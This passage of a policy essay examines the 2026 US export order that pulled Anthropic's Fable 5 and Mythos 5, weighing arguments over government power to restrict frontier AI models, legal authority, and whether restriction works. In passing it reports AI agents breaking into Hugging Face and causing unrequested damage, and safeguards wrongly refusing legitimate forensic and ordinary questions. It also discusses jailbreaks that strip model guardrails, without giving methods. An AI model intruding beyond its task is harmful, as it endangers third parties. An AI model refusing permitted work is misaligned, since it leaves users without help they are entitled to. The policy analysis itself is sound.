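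However, AI companies have sometimes held back on their own. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, though no government had ordered it to. OpenAI told Mills that it has since adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It is unclear whether companies will keep doing this as the cost rises. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both companies as preparing for what could be record-breaking stock market listings.

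Fear of rivals is the part of the claim that a government is best placed to address. The developers are in a prisoner's dilemma because each might prefer that all of them slow down, but any developer that slows down alone falls behind. An order that binds everyone removes that disadvantage. Many people in the industry seem to accept this reasoning. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

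This reasoning supports a rule for the whole industry, though, and fits poorly with an order against one company. In June the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Restricting only one company gives its rivals the same advantage that a cautious developer fears giving them by waiting.

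### What a government knows and can reach

Governments also have secret information that companies lack. An intelligence agency may learn that a hostile group is trying to get into a particular model, or already has, which could make a tolerable weakness urgent. A government that tests several developers' models can also compare them, which no single developer can do.

This argument is strong in principle, but the public record contains only one possible example. Tom's Hardware reported that a person familiar with the matter had told Semafor that the White House acted in June partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials never mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the Fable jailbreak. If the suspicion was real and officials didn't share it, they withheld the information most likely to have persuaded the company. The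 government learned of the jailbreak from Amazon, and as far as anyone has disclosed, Hugging Face and the developers uncovered the July breaches. If a government has better information, that therefore justifies requiring it to share the information with developers at least as much as it justifies letting it overrule them.

The argument from timing is stronger. Before a wide release, an order to the developer and its few testers covers every copy of a model unless someone has stolen one. Anthropic therefore pairs testing with security standards for the weights in its framework, reasoning that a model safe to deploy "is not safe if it can be stolen". Timing matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can fully withdraw after publication and which the federal voluntary framework does not cover.

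The opportunity to intervene lasts longer with a hosted model, because the provider can switch it off. In June, Anthropic pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of receiving the order, as Rozenshtein recounts. But a fast shutdown helps only after someone has noticed a problem. In July, OpenAI noticed nothing suspicious on its own side until six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended, and Anthropic's earliest cases went unnoticed for about three months.

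### Cars, drugs and aircraft

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to modern life and can kill many people if designed or operated badly. Governments do take such products off the market, and few people find this sinister.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if a car breaks a federal safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Its investigators work from complaints, crash reports and engineering tests. The manufacturer can answer the findings and contest the order in court, but manufacturers start most recalls themselves. Drug companies face their heaviest burden before sale, when they have to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through clinical trials that a drug is safe and works. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA cannot order a recall in most cases if it is a prescription drug, and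 usually asks the company to carry one out. The FDA can withdraw its approval, normally after offering a hearing, and the health secretary can suspend approval at once if a drug poses an imminent hazard.

Emergency orders based on incomplete evidence are not unique to AI. The closest match to the events of June comes from aviation. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX on March 13, 2019, three days after the second of two crashes that together killed 346 people. It did not yet know the full cause, but physical evidence from the crash site and satellite data suggested that the two flights had behaved alike. The FAA kept the aircraft grounded for twenty months.

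Much of this also applies to AI models. A developer can submit a model to tests before release, as a drug company does with a drug, and an agency can stop one model while leaving others in service. Withdrawing a model is easier than withdrawing any physical product. However, evidence of a defect is harder to establish. The FAA could point to two crashes and to a design that every 737 MAX shared. Fable 5 had caused no known accident when the government acted, and the mere existence of a jailbreak cannot count as a defect if, as Anthropic believes, every model probably has one. An agency would have to judge how much a particular jailbreak unlocks, without a measure comparable to a car's braking distance.

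The source of the danger also differs. A car recall deals with a defect that endangers the driver, whereas the June order dealt with what a malicious user might do to others. A better medical comparison for the order is the prescription, an access gate that limits who can obtain a drug. The July breaches look much more like a product defect, because the models did damage nobody asked for.

Such a power also needs institutions to carry it out. Anthropic concedes in its framework that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist, and proposes that developers assess themselves at first, with an outside evaluator to follow within six months. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, similarly concluded that most of what a rival proposal from OpenAI needs to function has yet to be built. The 737 MAX is a warning as well as a precedent, because the FAA had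 left much of its certification to Boeing's own employees.

### Companies that already test with the government

Sceptics of a new power can point out that the leading developers already give the government their models to test. Anthropic did so with Fable 5, and reported that the government's testers thought well of its safeguards. If voluntary cooperation works this well, compulsion might add only delay and the risk of abuse.

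Supporters of such a power reply that a test without consequences leaves the release decision with the company. Executive Order 14409 is entirely voluntary. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a critic who wrote that the order "drew the right map" but "stopped at the trailhead" because it did not bind anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release either. Voluntary disclosure also lets a company decide which incidents matter enough to disclose, and for two months Google judged that three intrusions did not. Testing before the launch of Fable 5 missed a bypass that Amazon's researchers found soon afterward, so someone has to be able to act on problems discovered after release.

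This answers the sceptic reasonably well, but it also reveals a weakness in proposals to check models at release. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and is a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that there will be pressure to rush anything required before a launch. She would rather have a technically capable agency assess the strongest models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, whether or not a launch is near.

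A government with power only over releases could not control a model that a company keeps for internal use, such as Anthropic's "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed the unreleased model in August and had no plans to sell it, though its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data. Mills found people at both Anthropic and OpenAI debating whether to keep all future frontier models in-house. An in-house model might still reach the outside world without going on sale, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

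## The case against control by one-off order

Many critics of the June order accept that a government may sometimes have to stop a model. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls the order the worst version of a licensing regime. These critics object to officials deciding case by case, by private letter, without a public rule.

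### A standard nobody could read

Before June 12 the Commerce Department had published no criteria for restricting an AI model already in use. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* treats this as the first problem to fix. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The June order also came before the classified tests required by Executive Order 14409 could have started, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), so the executive order had not yet produced even a secret standard.

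It has since produced one, but officials share the classified threshold with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", Axios reported. Some of this secrecy is defensible. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that detailed tests of hacking ability could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems.

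Most critics grant this. On September 9, 28 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer advocates at Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some parts. The Atlantic Council would likewise keep some technical details classified, but it wants four things made public:

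- the capabilities that trigger a review;
- the line between a bug the developer can patch and a national-security emergency;
- the notice a company gets before an order takes effect;
- the way to appeal an order or narrow it.

An attacker could probably not do much with that list. The need for secrecy therefore justifies hiding the tests but not the rules, and this complaint is still valid. It may be difficult to address, because a published threshold between a bug and an emergency is only useful if someone can measure whether a jailbreak crosses it.

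The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in early September to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not determine about it, including which models it covers.

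### Reasons and appeals

Bloomberg and Reuters both saw the June 12 letter, which Anthropic had criticised for lacking specifics, but they described it differently. Bloomberg's report, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), says Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' report, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Dawn, 2026), says he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Both accounts can be right if Lutnick named the harm he feared but not the evidence that made it likely. A company can do very little to answer a claim of risk without that evidence.

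Cato also complains that the government produced no report of an expert-led evaluation. No such report is public, but experts apparently did examine the problem. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), White House officials asked the NSA to help review the vulnerabilities, and the NSA replied that Fable 5's guardrails could be stripped away. This sounds much more serious than the narrow bypass Anthropic described. Without seeing the NSA's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency found something worse or described the same bypass in stronger words.

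Without written reasons, it was also unclear how the order could end. David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem so that Fable could return to general release (Fortune, 2026). But an unnamed official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security apparatus was "hardened" (quoted in Transformer). Anthropic could work on fixing the problem but had almost no control over the government's security.

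Urgency can excuse the lack of a hearing before the order, but it does not explain why the government gave no public reasons in the eighteen days that followed. Defenders of the order can fairly say that it was fast. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm on the day of the letter, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and few people would have wanted a hearing first if a foreign intelligence service had been about to exploit the bypass. If the evidence was secret, officials may still have been able to share it with the company, since Anthropic engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes.

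Anthropic had some recourse, despite the complaint that it had no appeal. Lutnick's letter set out how to apply for an export licence, and the company's technical staff met officials almost every day. Anthropic was therefore able to present its evidence, but only after its models were offline and only to the government that had ordered the restriction. A company can also sue, so Cato goes too far in claiming that no recourse exists, but a lawsuit is a poor remedy for a product that loses customers every day it is unavailable. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the five Democratic senators, asked what companies could expect instead, including notice, deadlines for decisions and a way to have an order reconsidered.

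Lutnick had imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", so its length depended on him, and the dispute's settlement in just eighteen days is weak evidence that the informal process worked. When he partly relaxed the requirement on June 26, he reserved the right to change the list of permitted users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Other developers could also learn little from the settlement. The Atlantic Council contrasts it with many other export restrictions, which the Commerce Department explains in the Federal Register.

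### One company among several

Anthropic said other models could match Amazon's results, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed online. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders supported Anthropic in an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media reported that Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the effort.

Officials had already rejected this argument during the calls on June 12. A source told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak was simple and that other available models could achieve the same results, but that officials insisted the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

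The comparison with GPT-5.5 is weaker than it looks, because it shows only what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5 so far, which may be less than a determined attacker could get. If someone widened the bypass, they would expose the full abilities of Mythos 5, a much stronger model than GPT-5.5. That could justify treating Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 differently. But the government has never shown publicly that anyone could widen the bypass, so outsiders can't tell whether the charge of unequal treatment is fair. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests that officials were not worried only about Anthropic.

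Transformer suspects a worse motive, that an administration already feuding with Anthropic over military uses of its models took the chance to hurt the company. Sacks rejected any connection with that dispute. The warning came from Amazon, and Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks, both of which support his account. The Center for American Progress thinks the administration's record of targeting its opponents leaves little reason to give it the benefit of the doubt. The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. With a published standard, outsiders could have asked whether Fable 5 failed to meet it instead of guessing at motives.

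### A voluntary scheme with a ban behind it

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a de facto licensing system. It concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but says officials now set the standards for frontier models, decide who gets early access, and determine when the public can have them. Its argument relies heavily on the case of GPT-5.6, whose limited launch Sam Altman announced as "bad news". When the restriction ended, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light".

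People with quite different politics agree. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the scheme to Semafor as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called it a system of "soft compliance", in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides its model poses a national security risk, as Gao reported. The Brennan Center makes a similar prediction. Companies that disagree with the government at the end of the 30-day review could apparently release their models anyway, but they would know that they might face legal and financial consequences.

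The administration responds that it does not approve releases and that companies have agreed to its terms. But Anthropic agreed while its best models were under a ban, and OpenAI called the government reviews unsustainable even as it complied. Such agreements show that companies would rather cooperate than fight, but they are weak evidence that the companies felt free to refuse.

Still, "licensing" is not quite the right word, because a licensing system makes it illegal to release a model without permission, and the June 2 order creates no such rule. Such a rule would need a basis in statute, as Just Security points out. The critics are inferring a general threat from one order and one request, and only a company that refused a request and launched anyway could test that inference.

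Cato's version of the argument also warns that companies that do not submit to the tests will probably face retaliation, but Anthropic submitted Fable 5 for testing and its cooperation did not protect it. A person close to the company even told Reuters that the government had approved the model's deployment. Such approval is worth less to a developer than a licence, which protects its holder until someone revokes it under known rules.

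### Favourites and incumbents

A government that controls early access can also use it to do favours. The Center for American Progress imagines officials deciding before an election that the Republican National Committee is a "trusted partner" and the Democratic National Committee is not. One party would then campaign with a better model than the other, and voters might never find out. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a rival in which his family has invested. The Brennan Center worries about developers who have donated to Trump or his projects and can plead their case to him directly.

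These are hypothetical cases, and neither organisation shows that officials have chosen early users for political reasons. Someone also has to choose the first users in any staged release. Until the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own, often including their major business customers, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But a private company's choice does less damage, because an organisation that Anthropic turns away can still try OpenAI, whereas officials who control both lists can shut it out of both. The list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5 in June was an annex to a private letter, so any favouritism would be hard to detect.

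The charge that secrecy helps the largest AI companies is less convincing. The coalition of 28 groups argued that a framework shared only with those companies could entrench them and lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry controls its own regulator. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) and a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet*, made much the same case. The White House did generally leave smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. But the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities, which few small companies build. The companies whose launches the government disrupted, Anthropic and OpenAI, were two of the supposed beneficiaries.

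Secrecy is more likely to hurt a company that is approaching the frontier and cannot find out whether its next model will be covered. Secrecy would also hurt open-weight developers if the administration extended the framework to them, because they would face rules that their larger rivals had helped draft.

### Allies and foreign customers

In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the export order took it away days later. Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, cites this as evidence that American control of AI has become too volatile for other countries to plan around. The order shut out cyber defenders in allied countries and restricted access for foreign AI safety institutes. Chatham House thinks this weakens the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in an AI-related crisis, such as a global financial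 crash.

The five senators argue that if access to American models can disappear without notice, companies and governments abroad may turn to Chinese models as a hedge, even though those models carry risks of censorship and espionage. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) also warned that the restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign sales.

The senators offer two pieces of evidence, and neither is strong. First, shares in a Chinese AI lab on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June order, but that mainly shows what investors expected. Second, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because American developers' own safeguards blocked the forensic work. The government had not cut off Hugging Face's access to anything. The senators suggest that American developers are overcorrecting because they cannot tell what the government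 wants, which is possible but hard to prove.

Neither Chatham House nor the senators give figures for foreign customers who have switched, so the loss of trust is still a prediction, though a believable one. Even though Fable 5 came back, a hospital or ministry abroad deciding whether to build its systems around an American model would have to consider that the service might suddenly be withdrawn again.

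### What the critics would do instead

The critics agree far more about what was wrong in June than about what should replace the order. Cato considers the drug approval process "deeply flawed" and a bad model for AI, open to capture and political pressure. Yet it argues that even a process like the FDA's would limit officials more than the present arrangement does, because they would have to tie decisions to specific risks, publish their reasoning and hear appeals, and Congress would define their powers. Cato therefore wants a statute limited to significant risks. In October, Cato's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) again warned that few clear limits apply to the government's power to punish AI companies.

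The Center for American Progress would give the president more explicit power to restrict models, but only temporarily. Congress might allow such restrictions on condition that the administration disclosed them and the courts could review them. Congress might also be able to override them.

Under the Atlantic Council's more detailed proposal, Commerce could restrict a model only after CAISI had made a written finding. To suspend public access in an emergency, the executive branch would have to show broad, ongoing harm and send its finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

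These rules would have had mixed results in June. The time limit would have changed nothing, because Commerce lifted the controls after eighteen days. Congress would have seen the government's evidence in the first week. The requirement of ongoing harm would probably have blocked the order, since Fable 5 had caused no known damage. But that requirement would also make officials wait if they discovered a universal jailbreak before any criminal had used it. An emergency rule should probably let the government act on a serious and imminent risk.

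The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, opposes any power of approval. In May, before the order, it argued that a regulatory choke point created with good intentions "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for a later administration. It preferred voluntary testing, in which developers would share models that have materially new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. The institute saw it as an advantage that this would need no new law. But avoiding new legislation is not enough to keep the government from blocking models. In June, the Commerce Department stopped two AI models by invoking export law, although Congress had never created a power to approve them. Whether or not export law allowed that, opponents of an approval power would now need Congress to restrict powers that officials already claim.

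### Better procedure or less power

Commerce could address several of these complaints by publishing its criteria, giving its reasons in writing, and letting someone outside the department hear appeals. It could also apply the same threshold to every developer, so that a company in Anthropic's position could compare its treatment with its rivals'. Publishing the framework would remove most of any advantage the large companies have gained from reading it first.

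Better procedure would only partly reassure allies. Even a clear and fair US rule could cut off foreign users in an emergency. Foreign governments would know the risk in advance, but some would still decide not to depend on American models.

Favouritism and the implied threat are harder to remove. Published criteria and court review would make it riskier for an official to reward friends, but somebody would still have to judge which organisations deserve trust. An official who can stop a launch can also get concessions from a company without issuing an order, which leaves a court with no order to review. The Center for American Progress would accept some of this risk so that the government can act against a dangerous model. The James Madison Institute objects to the executive having that discretion at all, so better procedures would not satisfy it.

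## The case that control fails in practice

A published standard, written reasons and a right of appeal would make an order fairer, but not effective. Other sceptics doubt that even a lawful, even-handed order can keep a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it. A week after the June order, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) that the government's actions "won't help" because the problem is the general rise in AI capabilities, not any one model.

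Two independent arguments support the claim that control fails in practice. The engineering argument is that access gates leak, and the containment argument is that capabilities spread.

### Sorting users and uses

A government that wants to restrict a model without withdrawing it needs somebody to tell permitted use from forbidden use. The engineering argument is that nobody can do this well enough:

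1. An access gate must sort either people, by who they are, or requests, by what they ask for.
2. Sorting people goes wrong because misusers can borrow, buy or fake an acceptable identity, while some honest users cannot prove theirs.
3. Sorting requests goes wrong because a harmful request and a harmless one often look the same.
4. Determined misusers try again, or try another model, while many honest users give up.
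5. A gate therefore prevents less harm than its count of refusals suggests, and it costs honest users more.

The third premise is most plausible for hacking. In *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Alex Stamos, who organised the security leaders' letter against the June order, told Hendrix (2026) that a model that writes code has to be able to find bugs in order to check its own work. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety research group FAR.AI, thinks biology is easier to restrict, but the restrictions still affect innocent people. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he recalls asking Fable 5 how sake ferments and being switched to a weaker model. More seriously, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) warns that filtering out virology to hinder bioterrorists may also hinder scientists trying to fight disease.

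Wrong refusals also delayed Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recounts that staff had to switch to an open-weight model on the company's own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. Hugging Face had the skill to do that during an emergency, but a small hospital probably would not.

Misusers can switch models too. Gleave told Axios in June that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market." FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so security depends heavily on the weakest model the attacker can reach.

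This remark counts against restricting one company's model while leaving comparable ones online, but it does not show that gates are useless. FAR.AI uses it to argue for a minimum standard for every developer, since known defences exist for all the weaknesses it found in the weaker models. Repeated attempts also cost money and may attract the attention of a provider's security staff. Gleave believed for years that attackers would always win, but he now thinks that, with the right technology, defenders can stop models from giving detailed, sustained help with harmful requests.

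He is less hopeful about requests with both good and bad uses. He thinks providers should allow many of them and accept that some people will abuse them. He also expects that if every American developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China. Better gates would not help then, and control would depend on whether anyone can contain the capability at all.

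### Why containment might fail

Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any fixed level of performance gets much cheaper. A government worried about who leads the field can watch the few companies with enormous computing clusters, but one worried about a novice hacking the power grid has to control a fixed capability that a growing number of people can afford.

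Toner asks readers to imagine that each year a nuclear weapon needed less uranium, at a lower level of enrichment. Inspectors could begin with a few large facilities, but eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The inspections would become more invasive and less effective.

The second premise is that nobody can recall copies of a model's weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that anyone who obtains a copy can compress the model to run on cheaper hardware or build it into an autonomous agent without the developer knowing. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that gated models, whose weights are kept private, can leak too, and that other people can rebuild them independently.

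If both premises hold, restriction can only gain time. Schneier assumes that rival frontier models are a few months behind and open ones less than a year behind, and concludes that a ban "only serves to delay the problem for a short while". Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach much the same conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They argue that nuclear controls were partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, but that AI has no such physical bottleneck, so any attempt to contain it "would face constant erosion". They also expect that a government that refuses to accept this will keep extending its controls, first to open-weight models, then to ordinary access over the internet, and perhaps to researchers' movements.

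Advocates of open models make a similar case. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, objected in June that an export control "only works on something that lives in one place". In July, 235 companies, including Nvidia and Amazon, signed a letter that Microsoft organised and published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports the letter's argument that relying only on closed models is "not inherently safe", partly because attackers can breach them. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also denies that open systems are inherently less secure.

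Many of these signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their point about breaches is fair, but it doesn't fully support that conclusion. Developers keep some control over a closed model unless it leaks, but they give up that control the day they release an open one.

Toner also limits the containment argument to people who misuse AI, and does not extend it to AI systems that escape human control. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, stopping them would have stopped the attack, regardless of what other developers could build.

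### When restriction pays

A simple formula shows what each argument contributes. It uses four quantities:

- r is the harm per month that open access to the model would cause.
- s is the share of that harm that happens anyway, because misusers pass the gate or use another model.
- c is the monthly cost of the restriction to legitimate users.
- T is the number of months until the capability is common.

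Each month, the restriction prevents r(1 − s) of harm and costs c. Over its useful life, then:

Net gain = T × (r(1 − s) − c)

The gain is positive only if r(1 − s) is greater than c, which means that s must be below 1 − c/r.

Suppose open access to a model would cause $100 million of harm a month, restricting it would cost legitimate users $20 million a month, and the capability will be common in six months. The restriction is worthwhile only if s, the share of the harm that happens anyway, is below 1 − 20/100, or 0.8. If s is 0.5, the restriction prevents $50 million of harm a month, for a net gain of $180 million over six months. If s is 0.9, it prevents only $10 million a month, for a net loss of $60 million over the same period. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, but misusers have more ways around the restriction in the second.

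How long a restriction lasts (T) affects the size of the result but not whether it is a gain or a loss. A few good months are worth having, so "it only buys time" is not an objection by itself. A short delay becomes a problem when the restriction also has a one-off cost, such as lost trust among foreign customers. If that cost were $100 million, a restriction that gained $30 million a month would have to last more than three months to pay for itself.

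In practice, s would rise as other developers caught up. If it rose steadily from 0.5 to 1 over the six months, it would pass 0.8 after about three and a half months. A government should lift the restriction then, well before the capability is common everywhere, because each further month of restriction would do more harm than good.

In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 could match Amazon's results, in effect claiming that s was close to 1. If someone could have widened the bypass, s would have been lower for the extra harm. The security leaders who wrote to the administration were also concerned with c. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), they argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. If c were larger than r, even a perfect gate would do more harm than good.

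A single value of s may not show which attackers the restriction stops. Commey separates sophisticated attackers, who can steal a model, copy it or find a foreign substitute, from opportunists, who mostly use whatever is easy to get. Suppose that in the same example sophisticated groups account for $60 million of the monthly harm and opportunists for $40 million, with s at 0.95 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The restriction then prevents $31 million of harm a month, enough to justify its cost, but only $3 million of that is harm that sophisticated groups would have caused.

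That is awkward for the June order, since Lutnick's letter reportedly cited the danger from foreign military intelligence. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) concede in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that the expertise needed to build attack tools holds back the typical attacker, but they consider this largely irrelevant to the state-aligned groups and organised criminals whom such policies target.

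### Using the time

The main reply to the sceptics is that a leaky, temporary restriction can still be worthwhile if people use the time to repair their defences. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its general spread an "adaptation buffer". During that period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Before the current dispute, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) had described the period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors as crucial for building resilience.

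Several of the sceptics accept that delay has value. Schneier allows that it could be useful but doubts that governments can coordinate well enough to use it. Kapoor and Narayanan think that if restriction gains only a few months, improving defences becomes the urgent priority. The practical disagreement is therefore more about whether anyone will use the time to improve defences than about whether the time is useful.

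The simple formula leaves these repairs out because it stops counting at month T. To include them, let V be the later harm that people avoid because the restriction gave them time for repairs they would not otherwise have made soon enough:

Net gain = T × (r(1 − s) − c) + V

Restriction now produces a net gain if s is below 1 − c/r + V/(rT). In the invented example, a V of $60 million raises the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, so the restriction that previously lost $60 million would break even.

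V depends on a race between defenders and attackers. Commey gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders put protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the model's public release. If μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish, λ the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years, the chance is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

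In one of Commey's illustrations, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months. A one-year head start gives the defenders about an 11 per cent chance of finishing first, and even an endless one would not raise that above one in nine. Extending the restriction would therefore achieve almost nothing, whereas faster patching would help a great deal. The two terms in the expanded formula are also linked, because if s is high due to attackers already having other models, fewer repairs can come in time. A government therefore cannot assume that a large V will make up for a very leaky restriction.

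Some evidence suggests that defenders use a head start. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) studied Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Within six months, firms with access had more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms, and the increase was largest for serious flaws. But the study did not measure how quickly users installed the fixes. Krikorian reports that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in open-source projects, 97 of which had been patched. Most of the 1,596 flaws were not working exploits, and the programme was less than two months old, but the figures suggest that finding flaws is no longer the slowest step.

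V can also be negative if a restriction takes tools away from the people making repairs. Anthropic's new classifier counts as a repair made during the June interruption, but outside defenders lost access to Mythos 5, which they could have used on their own systems. The buying-time reply is therefore a much better argument for a staged release that starts with defenders than for a recall from everyone.

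Restricting open-weight models has a further advantage that neither version of the formula includes. A government that delays publication can still allow it later, but nobody can reverse it once it has happened. This makes waiting more attractive when r is very uncertain, especially if the worst outcomes would be catastrophic.

Some vulnerabilities are also easier to repair than others. Gleave hopes that AI will eventually help programmers rewrite vulnerable software in safer languages and prove parts of it correct. He sees no equivalent for biology, because nobody can rewrite the human genome to resist viruses, and vaccines designed faster would still need trials and manufacturing. Kapoor and Narayanan would focus on the steps between having information and making a weapon, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

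## Does export law reach the use of a hosted model?

The government's June order relied on export law, which officials have mostly applied to goods, software and designs that leave the country. When a person in Toronto asks Claude a question, they receive a few paragraphs of text, but the model does not move. Whether that counts as an export depends on technical definitions, and the June order is hard to fit into them.

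Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis for the order. The Act is the Commerce Department's main authority over "dual-use" exports, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. The administration explained little, and in August the five Democratic senators were still asking which legal authorities it meant to use, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).

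### Items, technology and exports

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations cover every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world, apart from some listed exclusions. An item can be a physical good, software or "technology". A covered item needs a licence only if another provision requires one, usually because the item is on the Commerce Control List and is going to a particular country, or because of who will use it and for what.

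The export regulations define "technology" more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as information necessary for the development, production, use or repair of an item, or for a few similar activities. The Pentagon's technology-security agency, DTSA, reprints the definition in *Technology Definitions*. The information can take any form, from a blueprint to a conversation, and includes instructions for building a controlled machine tool. Information that doesn't meet the definition, such as a sonnet, falls outside the regulations.

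Two kinds of export matter for AI. The first is sending an item out of the country by any means, including over the internet. The second is a deemed export, which is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* treats such a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer reads controlled plans in a California office, the plans count as exported to India. The deemed-export rule does not apply to object code, the form of a program that a machine runs and people generally don't read.

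The deemed-export rule also leaves out many non-citizens. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* reproduces an older version of the text, which exempts permanent residents and certain protected people. Anthropic's description of the June directive refers to "any foreign national", which would include a Canadian with a green card. If the directive used those words literally, it went further than the rule does.

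A release occurs when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange that information in speech or writing. Contact with the item alone is not enough. Someone chatting with Fable 5 learns nothing about its weights, just as an airline passenger doesn't learn how to build a jet engine by flying.

### How a letter binds one company

Commerce normally imposes licence requirements through published rules, but it can also impose one on a single company, privately and immediately, by sending an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.1 General provisions* lists nine provisions under which officials can inform a company that it needs a licence. Several concern nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and others concern military or military-intelligence users. A company notified while a shipment is on its way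 has to halt it until it has a licence.
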